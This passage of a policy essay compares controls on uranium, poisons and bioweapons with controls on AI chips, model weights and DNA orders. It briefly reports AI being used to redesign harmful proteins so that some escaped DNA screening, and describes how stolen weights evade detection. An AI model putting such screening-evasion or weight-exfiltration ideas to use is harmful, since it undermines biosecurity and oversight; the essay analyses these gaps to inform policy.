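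Prior control is also easier for officials when a dangerous material has few innocent uses, as Mill's argument about poisons suggests. Hardly anyone needs sarin, so society loses almost nothing by banning it, whereas a ban on chlorine would deprive cities of a common way to make water safe to drink.

A visible plant makes a weapon easier to control only if someone is allowed to inspect the plant and can tell what it is for. Japanese police had evidence about Aum's plant but hesitated to enter it. An inspector at Biopreparat might have walked past fermenters and seen nothing suspicious.

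A lack of skill can also limit misuse. Libya couldn't make good use of the centrifuges it had bought, and Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempt to use anthrax as a weapon. In a 2025 experiment, AI models did little to help novices do laboratory work, and a later analysis listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* found that the models often gave wrong advice. Better models may make a lack of skill less of a barrier.

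### Whether chips, weights and DNA orders are like uranium

Computing chips are the closest equivalent in AI to a controlled material such as enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide from satellites. To identify who could train a frontier model, a government can start by finding out who has the chips.

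But chips have an enormous number of innocent uses, and an inspector can't tell what they are computing by counting them. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, whereas engineers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, and officials would have to watch far more buyers. Running a finished model takes fewer chips still, so chip controls are much better at restricting the companies that build models than the criminals who misuse them.

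Model weights are more like Khan's drawings than uranium. A trillion weights, at one byte each, fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so counting them will not reveal the theft. IAEA inspectors can hope to discover missing uranium before anyone turns it into a bomb, but a thief could start using stolen weights the same day. Officials can control weights only while they remain on a few well-guarded computers, as Anthropic's did in June 2026.

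Prior control is partly effective for DNA orders. Most customers still depend on a supplier, which sees the sequence and can refuse to make it, and one bad supplier is easier to investigate than thousands of anonymous users. But DNA is cheap, customers can bypass suppliers by using benchtop machines, and screening software needs constant updates. In October 2025, researchers reported that AI could redesign the sequences of harmful proteins so that some escaped screening, according to the Hindustan Times. Software companies released fixes before the study was published.

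A DNA supplier that screens its customers could still refuse an order from someone who has downloaded the virus-prediction program, and report him to the FBI. But under the November 2026 policy, a buyer using his own money can choose a supplier that doesn't screen.
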